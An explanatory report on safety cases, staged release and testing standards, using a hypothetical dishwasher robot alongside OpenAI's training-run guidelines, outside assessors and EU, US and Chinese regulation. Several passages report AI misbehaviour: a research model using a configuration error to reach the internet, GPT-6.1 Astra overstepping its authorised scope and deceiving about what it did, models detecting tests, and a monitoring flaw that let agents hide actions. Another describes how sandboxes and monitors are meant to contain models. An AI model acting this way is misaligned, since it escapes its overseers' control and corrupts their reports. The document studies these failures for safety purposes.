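Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries, but the debate about using them for the most capable AI models is new. To make a safety case, the developer starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. The developer should also state when the argument lapses, for example after a software update, so that the company doesn't keep citing an argument that was sound only for an earlier version of the product.

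*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the main arguments a developer can make that an AI model is safe. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, using tests of dangerous abilities as evidence. For a more capable model, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are effective or that it won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI can no longer argue that GPT-6 Astra lacks the necessary abilities in cybersecurity, since it has placed the model at its "Critical" level. The remaining arguments are harder to support with tests, particularly if the model detects that it is being tested.

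### A safety case for the dishwasher robot

Suppose the top claim is that, for one year, in homes with children under five, a robot loading the dishwasher will injure someone less than once in 100,000 working hours. That allows ten injuries per million hours. A short version of the case could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Main support | Evidence | Lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blow from the arm stays too weak to bruise | Tests | Blows against a force sensor, in many poses and with many loads | The padding wears out or the arm changes |
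| The policy can't override the force limit | Design argument | Circuit diagrams that an outside engineer has checked | The electronics or their software change |
| The robot can stop without falling | Tests | Stops triggered at random moments | The balance controller changes |
| The robot doesn't pick up knives | Tests | Trials with knives hidden among spoons | The policy or the camera changes |
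| A child is within reach in at most one fall in 20 | Assumption | Observations in a few homes | Records from homes show a higher share |
| Customers' homes resemble the test homes | Assumption | A survey of buyers | The maker sells to a new kind of household |
| The hazard analysis missed nothing serious | Assumption | Field trials without surprises | An unlisted kind of accident happens |

The design argument for the force limit saves an enormous amount of testing. Suppose trials show that the arm bumps into someone once in 100 working hours. A test rig that strikes a force sensor every ten seconds can deliver 30,000 blows in about 83 hours. If none of them is too hard, the rule of three puts the limit's failure rate below one blow in 10,000. The arm should then bruise someone less than once in a million hours:

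$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Showing this directly would take three million hours of operation in people's homes. Testing on a rig can replace those hours only if the policy can't override the limit and the impacts on the rig resemble real ones. For example, if the electronics fail mainly after an hour of heavy use, tests on a rig that stays cool won't reveal the fault.

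Falls use up more of the allowance. Suppose the robot makes one controlled stop per 100 hours and has passed 300 test stops without falling. Up to 1% of stops could still end in a fall, or 100 falls per million hours. If a child is within reach in one fall in 20 and is hurt every time, falls would cause five injuries. Adding the one from the arm brings the total to six of the ten permitted injuries, which leaves four for knives, hot water and unforeseen hazards.

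But if a child is within reach in one fall out of five, falls alone could cause 20 injuries per million hours, and the case fails. The result depends as much on where children play as on how well the robot stops. The maker could test 3,000 stops instead of 300. If none went wrong, the possible number of falls would drop to a tenth.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls for a written argument long before release. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

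OpenAI had already interrupted training more than once by then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August measures to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level.

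In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. That was three days after OpenAI published its guidelines.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, describe what the guidelines ask for:

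- People and AI agents review the training data, and developers adjust the graders to penalise cheating.
- Developers track how often the model recognises a test and set a level that blocks the run.
- Automated graders don't see the model's chain of thought, so training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning from monitors.
- Attackers use saved versions of the model to look for ways out of the sandbox, and also test every service the model could reach.
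- Developers store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.
- A monitoring system alerts someone on call and can pause a run automatically.
- Staff raise objections in a "pre-mortem", an exercise in imagining how the run could go wrong, and the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve the run.

These precautions are sensible, but listing them doesn't show that they are enough. In the kitchen example, a maker could tick off "force limit tested" and "stops tested" without noticing that falls might use up the whole allowance. thezvi doubts that the whole of OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but considers it far better than current practice.

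### Checking the developer's argument

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer may write one to justify a decision it has already made. Suppose the robot's launch date is fixed and the team finds that a child is within reach in one in five of the robot's falls. The team could test more stops, or it could decide that mealtimes are not typical, exclude them and get one in 20. It could do the second without lying, and the finished document may look just as thorough.

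The usual reply is that someone independent should try to refute the case. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

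- Training did not give the models an incentive for it.
- Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A developer could use the same four statements as sub-claims in a safety case. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

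OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

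thezvi points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and that their access falls well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, the chief executive, had pledged in September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed say that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they also worked closely on METR's report about Hugging Face and know what an outsider would need to see.

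Even limited outside reviews have found serious problems. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A safety case that relied on monitoring would have been wrong on that point. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. To verify a fix, assessors need enough access to repeat the attack.

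### Releasing in stages

A maker can limit the damage from a wrong argument by starting with a few homes. The table shows a possible plan for the dishwasher robot, assuming that each robot works two hours a day.

| Stage | Homes and time | Working hours | Injury rate that a clean record rules out | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' homes | 10 for 60 days | 1,200 | More than one in 400 hours | The robot falls or hurts anyone |
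| Volunteers | 100 for 90 days | 18,000 | More than one in 6,000 hours | It hurts anyone, or bumps into people more than once in 100 hours |
| Customers, dishes only | 1,000 for 180 days | 360,000 | More than one in 120,000 hours | It hurts two people, or one in a way not on the hazard list |
| Wider sale | 10,000 | 20,000 a day | Depends on the length of the record | The records no longer support the top claim |

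Only the third stage is long enough to support the top claim directly. Until it does, 1,110 households depend on the force limit and the rest of the argument, and the maker should tell them so. Even the third stage covers only dishes. If the maker adds laundry or cooking, it needs a new hazard analysis and should go back to a small number of homes for those tasks.

After a first injury in the third stage, it is better to pause, find the cause and extend the trial than to end it. The maker would then need about 470,000 hours to support its claim, instead of 300,000. A rule that ended the stage after any injury would be triggered 97% of the time by a robot that hurts someone once in 100,000 hours, and 30% of the time even by one that is ten times safer. The maker should write its stopping rules down before the trial starts, so that it isn't tempted to make an exception for a particular injury.

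OpenAI uses a similar sequence for AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research in sandboxes, internal deployment for employees' practical work, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it isn't yet sure how the model behaves. It relies more on alignment once the model has wider access.

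A small first stage of deployment protects people less well from an AI model than from a home robot, because even one model with internet access can attack companies anywhere, while a robot in an employee's kitchen can hurt only those nearby.

### A remote operator as a safeguard

As a temporary safeguard, a maker could have a person watch the robot run its policy and take over by remote control when something looks wrong. 1X offers this kind of remote control through NEO's Expert Mode.

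A remote operator is well placed to catch mistakes that depend on meaning and take a while to do harm. The operator might notice that the robot is holding someone else's tablets, or that it has left a knife pointing upwards in the cutlery basket. Collisions leave much less time. Before it stops, the arm travels

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{video}} + t_{\text{reaction}} + t_{\text{command}} + t_{\text{braking}})$$

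where $v$ is its speed. Suppose the arm moves at half a metre per second, the video and the command each take 0.1 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 0.5 seconds to react and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to brake. The arm then travels 45 centimetres, and a toddler running at 1.25 metres per second covers more than a metre in the same time. The force limit therefore has to work without the operator, and the robot has to stop safely by itself if the connection drops.

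The safeguard also reduces the family's privacy, because a stranger can see into their home. Software could blur people's faces, but then the operator might not notice that a child is in pain. Families will probably schedule sessions for when the kitchen is tidy and the children are out. That protects their privacy, but the maker learns little about how the robot behaves around children.

Supervised hours are also weak evidence about unsupervised ones because rescues hide injuries. If the operator prevents a share $c$ of injuries, the robot's injury rate on its own is

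$$\lambda_{\text{alone}} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{supervised}}}{1-c}$$

Suppose operators prevent 95% of the injuries a robot would otherwise cause. A record of 300,000 supervised hours without an injury then rules out rates above one injury per 100,000 hours for the supervised robot, but only rates above one per 5,000 hours for the robot alone. The maker could estimate the percentage that operators prevent by staging dangerous situations with a dummy and counting how many the operators catch, though operators who expect a test may pay closer attention than usual.

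If operators also take over the difficult parts of the chore, such as the wine glasses, the policy's hours in control will consist mostly of easy work. The records should therefore show who was in control at every moment, and the maker should investigate each takeover as a possible injury. The maker can also run the policy in the background while a person steers, and compare the action it would have chosen with the operator's. This comparison shows the policy's next move but not where a series of its moves would have led. When the maker withdraws the operators, it should treat the unsupervised robot as a new product and start again with a few homes.

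### When the software changes

An update usually gives the policy new weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. In the dishwasher case, this makes the knife trials and the figure of one bump per 100 hours out of date, but the measurements of the force limit remain valid. If the maker has recorded which evidence depends on which component, it knows what to test again.

Developers check for unwanted changes with a regression suite, a set of tests they run on every version. The robot's suite should include scenes where earlier versions failed or nearly hurt someone. If an update causes new failures in 2% of kitchen scenes, 100 randomly chosen scenes have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and 150 scenes have a 95% chance.

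These percentages assume that the robot always fails in a broken scene, which is optimistic. Cowling's robot arm got a different result in a third of the ball arrangements when the same model tried again. A tester who sees a new failure should therefore repeat the scene several times with both versions before blaming the update. The maker should also keep some scenes away from the people who train the policy, since a policy trained on the test scenes may improve only in those scenes.

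A newer version of a model can be worse than its predecessor. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra. The newer model overstepped its authorised scope, was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about what it had done, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems in a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so any later model will have to repeat the tests that this one failed.

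OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its reports on the most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. The duty to revise reports after changes matters far more than the six-month review, which would miss most new versions when they can be ready a month apart.

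### Near misses, rollback and recall

A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but didn't, such as a fall in an empty room. Near misses are more common than injuries, so counting them lets the maker detect a bad update sooner. Suppose 10,000 robots each work two hours a day and normally have one near miss per 1,000 hours. The fleet then has about ten near misses every half day. If an update doubles that to 20, the maker has good evidence of a problem the same day, because at the normal rate only about 0.3% of half-day periods would have 20 or more. If injuries normally occur once per 100,000 hours and the update doubles that rate too, equally strong evidence from injuries would take 50 days to collect, and about 20 people would be hurt in that time.

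The robot should log these events automatically, because owners won't report every stumble and employees may not want to delay a launch. The maker also has to decide what counts as an incident. thezvi argues that OpenAI should record a misalignment incident whenever a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This makes sense for the same reason that a robot's fall in an empty room should count, which is that the next one might cause harm.

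Under an OpenAI rule reported by Help Net Security, staff should pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, even if they haven't proved that something is wrong. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The quickest remedy for a bad update is often a rollback to the previous version. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can do this for every user at once. A robot may be offline or holding a pan of hot water when the command arrives, so it should change versions only when parked. The maker also has to check that the old software still works with any parts it has replaced since. If it has fitted a new gripper, for example, the tests of the old version no longer fully apply.

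A rollback can't repair a cracked joint or a faulty battery. For those faults, the maker may have to recall the robots, which means repairing, replacing or taking them back. Before the first sale, it should have a way to trace which parts are in each robot by serial number and to reach each owner. Until the robots are repaired, it can switch off the affected function remotely, for example by blocking heavy loads if a wrist joint is weak.

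### The lawsuit against Figure

The people who decide whether a system is ready often have a stake in the launch, and delaying it costs money. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a maker $30 million in lost sales and remove a 10% chance of accidents that do $500 million of harm. The testing would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the maker would have to pay for only $200 million of the harm, testing would save it only $20 million on average, and launching early would be more profitable.

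Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, notes that investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit.

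Gruendel says he warned Figure's chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that the complaint alleges the Figure 02 robot used more force than necessary during testing. Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports that, according to his lawyers, Figure fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints".

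Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports Gruendel's further allegation that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to two prospective investors, in the same month that the company closed a large investment round. Gruendel believes this could have misled investors. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance, that his allegations are false and that it will discredit them in court. These press accounts date from around the time of the filing and report no court ruling.

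The danger depends on whether something reliably limits the robot's force near people, so the claim about force, even if true, isn't enough to show whether the robot was unsafe. Records of the impact tests and the refrigerator incident would therefore be more useful than either side's description of them.

Other employees have made similar complaints. OECD's *Whistleblower Sues Boeing's Wisk Over Rushed AI Air Taxi Software Testing* (2026) reports a former software manager's allegation that Wisk fired her after she objected to cuts in required testing. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a comparable claim about the chatbot Grok. These lawsuits can't show how common the problem is, because employees whose employers act on their warnings have no reason to sue, and some dismissed employees may exaggerate.

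David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned. He thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blames the culture more than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Competition adds to the pressure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company wants common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability, but it doesn't say who would enforce them. It prefers to measure capability by perplexity,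 which reflects how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify its published figures.

A company can reduce some of this pressure on its own. thezvi wants many people at different levels, including the board and technical staff, to be able to block a model's training or release, so that the decision doesn't rest with one layer of management. A robot maker could give its head of safety a veto that only the board can overrule, and only in writing. It could also keep every version of the safety case and record who made each change and why. The board could then trace a change such as the removal of a section shortly before a meeting with investors.

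## Which standards and laws require testing before release?

Few rules require a developer to run a particular test before release. European law requires manufacturers to show that a machine is safe before selling it, but lets them choose most of the tests. American law mostly applies after a product has hurt someone. For general-purpose AI models, some rules require evaluations or audits, but none sets a score that a model must reach. An employee who thinks a launch is premature can therefore rarely point to a legal limit that the product exceeds.

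### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard is a document in which experts from companies, laboratories and governments agree on requirements or methods. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes many standards but can't force anyone to follow them. ZDNet Korea reported a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American trade association for automation. She said that standards are not law, but companies have to comply once customers or regulators ask for certification.

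A retailer can refuse to stock a robot without a certificate, and an insurer can charge its maker more or decline to cover it. If the dishwasher robot breaks a child's arm and the case goes to court, the family's lawyer will ask why the maker skipped a test that the standard describes. Following the standard helps the maker's defence but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, because a court may decide that a known hazard called for more than the standard required. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine makers to consider the current state of science and technology in their risk assessments, even where no official standard exists yet.

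A standard has the most legal force when a law refers to it. EU product laws set broad goals, such as protecting people from moving parts, and the European Commission can recognise a "harmonised" standard as a way to meet them. A maker that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume the product meets the goals the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A maker may use other methods but must prove that they work.

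Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements. For the dishwasher robot, the file would include the hazard analysis, the impact measurements, the circuit diagrams of the force limit and a signed declaration. The maker can often do the whole assessment itself. For some riskier products, EU law also requires a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to do such checks.

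### ISO 13482 and its critics

The main safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482. Its current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that carry people, robots that physically assist them and "mobile servant" robots. *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, from the British standards body BSI, includes fetching plates of food and picking things up from the floor among the chores it lists, so the standard covers a kitchen robot.

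ISO has been revising this edition since November 2021, according to *Robotics*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute. In June 2026 ISO still listed the new text as a final draft awaiting approval, and ISO does not appear to have published it since.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that national bodies voted on in autumn 2024, addresses hazards one at a time, including falling over with a load, falling after a collision and making wrong autonomous decisions. For most of them, it covers safe design, protective devices, information for the user, and verification and validation, in that order. New clauses deal with cybersecurity and data privacy. The draft applies only to robots built after its publication, so the longer publication is delayed, the more robots will fall under the 2014 edition.

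The draft also sets how reliable each safety function must be, based on how severe, likely and avoidable the harm is. It builds on ISO 13849, which sorts safety functions into performance levels from a to e. At level d, a function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If 10,000 robots each worked two hours a day with force limits that only just met this level, one of those limits would fail about every 50 days. The failure would hurt someone only if the arm then hit them too hard. The policy that loads the dishes has no required level because it isn't a safety function.

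In a separate technical report, ISO (2020) describes test methods for the 2014 edition. Testers measure the forces in a collision, send the robot over steps, gaps and slopes, check how far from an obstacle it stops, and cut the connection to its remote control. The maker chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment. When ISO published the methods, few laboratories had tried them. Too few suitable facilities existed worldwide for a formal round-robin test, in which several laboratories test the same thing to see whether their results agree.

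The introduction to *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, IEEE Spectrum's May 2026 interview with technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee, goes too far in claiming that the revision sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The 2024 draft contains binding requirements for safety functions, and the 2020 report gives pass and fail criteria for many tests. No ISO standard has its own means of enforcement, since that is up to laws and markets.

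Lee's own claim, which is narrower and better supported, is that the standard lacks binding criteria and tests for hazards that arise because the person and the robot change each other's behaviour. For example, a toddler who learns that the robot always stops for her may start running at it for fun. The robot stops as well as before, but she now depends on it to stop twenty times a day. The only test of autonomous decisions in the 2020 report checks whether the robot identifies objects correctly, so a robot could pass by recognising the child and still respond to her badly.

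Lee also asks whose way of walking a standard should treat as normal, and objects that older people, who are often the intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write it. The 2024 draft leaves this question partly open. It refers to a standard with figures for how fast people approach machines, and requires makers to consider whether those figures suit elderly people and children. Two makers could both claim to have done so even if one timed adults walking and the other timed toddlers running. ISO could close this gap by naming a minimum set of people to represent in tests, such as a crawling baby and an adult with a walking frame.

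### Where a legged home robot fits

A robot like NEO falls outside several of the newer standards. EN IEC 62849:2026 describes how to measure the performance of household robots. According to iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026), it covers indoor robots up to 1.75 metres tall that move on wheels or tracks. NEO meets the height limit but walks, so the standard does not cover it. Testers try at least three units of a model on ramps, door thresholds, cables and obstacles, and measure energy use. The standard contains no safety tests and no minimum score, so a maker can comply with it even if its robot performs badly.

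ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would cover robots that can fall over when they lose power. Such a fall causes the worst accident in the kitchen example. But the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers makers of other robots to standards such as ISO 13482. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the draft, and they aim to publish it around May 2028. That is 36 months after the project's approval, which Franklin considers fast for a standard.

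ISO is also drafting safety requirements that industrial and service robots would share. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026, excludes robots that ISO 13482 covers, so it wouldn't add testing requirements for them.

The draft of IEC 63682 may come closer to what a home robot needs. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (January 2026) is meant to set "particular requirements" for safety, a term usually used for standards that add to the general one for household appliances. BSI's catalogue entry doesn't list the tests, so it isn't clear whether they would cover a robot falling onto a child.

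For now, legged home robots fall under ISO 13482, while specialists in balancing robots are writing ISO 25785-1 for factories. A manufacturer could take tests for contact with people from ISO 13482 and tests for loss of balance from ISO 25785-1. It would still have to add tests for situations that don't occur in factories, such as a child on the floor.

### China's move towards mandatory standards

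China is planning binding standards specifically for humanoids. As a first step, a committee under the industry ministry released a voluntary framework in February 2026 that sorts standards into six areas, from components to safety and ethics. More than 120 organisations helped develop it, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). In ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026), Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree and a vice-chair of the committee, named common task definitions, evaluation systems and safety standards as the immediate priorities.

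In August the ministry proposed creating at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing humanoids and grading their capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In October Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that the market regulator had approved six national standards. One covers how humanoids perceive their surroundings. Its GB/T prefix marks it as recommended, so makers don't have to follow it.

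The ministry went further in December and gave the public one week to comment on a plan for mandatory standards. 72news.ru, a Russian regional outlet relaying the news agency RIA Novosti, reported that the plan included nine standards, with 18 months to develop each. On that schedule, they would be ready around the middle of 2028.

The published details concern a standard on ethics. Global Times (2026) reports that a robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on, and that users could turn off its emotional mode with one touch. A tester could check both quickly. The robot would also have to avoid encouraging emotional dependence, which is much harder to test because dependence may take months to develop and there is no obvious way to decide whether the robot has passed. The reports mention no force limit or fall test, although the other eight standards may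 contain them.

China's science ministry has separately issued ethical guidelines for robot research. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should make sure a person can take control and suspend or end the robot's operation. For a balancing robot, this again raises the problem of stopping without falling on someone.

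### European rules for machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Before selling a machine, a maker must assess its hazards, meet the regulation's safety requirements and complete a conformity assessment. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which can include AI that performs a safety function in a product. The Council of the EU (2026) says these requirements address problems such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack.

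A robot could have faced both the AI Act and the machinery rules at once, but in July 2026 the EU changed this with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. After that, a maker will do one assessment for the whole machine. Until then, the maker can use recognised standards from the AI Act to show that its AI meets the machinery requirements those standards cover.

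High-risk AI systems in other regulated products have the same deadline of August 2028. Those in sensitive uses that the AI Act lists separately must comply from 2 December 2027. Their original deadline was August 2026, before the relevant standards were final (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*).

For machines, the change leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the AI-specific requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that workers could die if an AI safety component fails. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) replies that a single assessment saves a typical small company up to €600,000 in its first year. Makers must still meet the general safety requirements during the gap, so they may not sell a robot without assessing its hazards. But assessors will have less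 detailed rules for judging a camera system meant to detect a child.

The AI requirements may also miss much of what can go wrong in a home, because they concern AI that performs a safety function, such as a system that detects children. The control policy that loads the dishes or fetches medicine may not count, although it could hand someone the wrong tablets. The general requirement to reduce the machine's hazards would have to cover that mistake.

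The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of "self-evolving" systems as crucial to the new rules. A balance controller that keeps learning in customers' homes would clearly need this assessment, but makers could argue that one trained in simulation and then frozen doesn't.

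A home robot might not count as machinery, because the EU Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. ISO's 2024 draft links its clauses to the Machinery Regulation, whereas IEC 63682 looks more like an appliance standard. If the robot is an appliance, it also needs a conformity assessment before sale, and the AI Act's high-risk duties might apply to it directly.

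If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a product directly under the AI Act before the August 2028 deadline, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to launch early, though a major update to the robot's control policy could end the exemption.

The Digital Omnibus also makes it easier to test high-risk AI in real conditions before sale. Each country may decide whether to allow such tests for machines, but before allowing them it must set detailed safeguards and notify the Commission. A maker could use this route for a trial in volunteers' homes.

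### American product-safety law

The United States doesn't require government approval before a company sells a home robot. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a maker must certify, based on testing, that its product meets any applicable federal safety rule. Products designed mainly for children need tests by an accepted outside laboratory. This stricter rule wouldn't normally apply to a kitchen robot, even if a toddler lives in the house.

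Makers have stronger duties after a product is sold. If a maker learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. Injured customers can also sue, which gives makers a reason to test, but each maker decides how much testing the risk justifies.

### Rules for general-purpose AI models

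The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The evaluations must include adversarial testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement. It can demand access to a model, run its own evaluation, restrict the model or order its withdrawal. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

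Despite these powers, developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. They can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. The Council of the EU notes that such a code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, so it carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. If a developer builds a high-risk product on its own general-purpose model and the product needs an outside assessment before release, the Commission is responsible for that assessment.

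Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Like OpenAI's six-month review of its reports, an annual audit would come too late to check most new versions before release. An auditor could still check afterwards whether the developer had followed its own release procedure for each one.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence against some injury claims. Standards gain force through the courts in a similar way. Certification would improve safety only if the certifiers were strict, and developers would have a reason to choose a lenient one. Another California bill, the 2025 version of AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, which could discourage such leniency.

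In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. A company that ignored its auditor might face embarrassment but would not break the law.

The table compares the rules. Entries for drafts and proposals describe what would happen if they took effect.

| Rule | What someone tests or checks | Who does it | When | What follows from failure |
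|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Hazards such as collisions, falls and batteries | The maker or a laboratory it hires | Before sale, if the maker chooses | No certificate, and a weaker position with buyers, insurers and courts |
| IEC 63682 (draft) | Safety of household robots | Probably the maker or a laboratory | After publication | Probably the same as for ISO 13482 |
| EN IEC 62849:2026 | Mobility, navigation and energy use of wheeled or tracked robots | The maker or a laboratory | Whenever the maker wants comparable figures | Nothing, because there is no pass mark |
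| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Hazards of balancing robots in industry | The maker or a laboratory | From about May 2028 | No certificate; home robots are outside its scope |
| China's nine mandatory standards (proposal) | Ethical safeguards and other subjects | Not yet clear | From about mid-2028 | Probably a ban on sale |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The machine's hazards and safety functions | The maker, plus a notified body for some learned safety functions | Before sale, from 20 January 2027 | No lawful sale, or a recall |
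| AI requirements for EU machinery | Robustness, accuracy and security of AI safety functions | Probably the same as for the rest of the machine | By 2 August 2028 | The same as for the Machinery Regulation |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Compliance with any federal rule that applies | The maker, or an outside laboratory for children's products | Before sale, with a duty to report hazards afterwards | Recall, penalties or lawsuits |
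| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Systemic risks, including through adversarial testing | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Commission powers since August 2026 | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, through an audit | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | An unfavourable audit |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Whether a model meets a certifier's requirements | A private body that the state designates | When the developer seeks certification | No certificate and no special defence in court |
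| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Whether AI auditors register and follow rules of conduct | The state | Before an auditor starts work | The auditor may not do audits that the bill covers |
| White House accord | Internal controls | The company and an external auditor | Since September 2026 | No legal penalty |

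## How soon are these systems expected, and how urgent does that make testing?

Simula's article on Betten's research mentions an expectation that general-purpose AI and home assistant robots will arrive "in five years or sooner", or by 2031 if counted from 2026. The article gives no source for this and doesn't define arrival, which could mean that robots are on sale, useful without a remote operator, or common. In late 2026, home robots were on sale but far from common, and no maker had shown that one could do varied chores alone. General-purpose AI models were already in wide use.

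### What customers can buy

PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, began handing over its Q1 and T1 "personal robots" on 1 October 2026. Global Times reports that both start at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000) and that the company finished its 10,000th robot in November, two weeks after its 5,000th. Some customers therefore have one, but the production figures don't show how many are in homes. Global Times describes products of this kind as companions, assistants and service platforms, and gives no evidence that either model can load a dishwasher. A robot that mainly keeps people company needs battery and fall tests, but not tests of how it handles knives mixed in with spoons.

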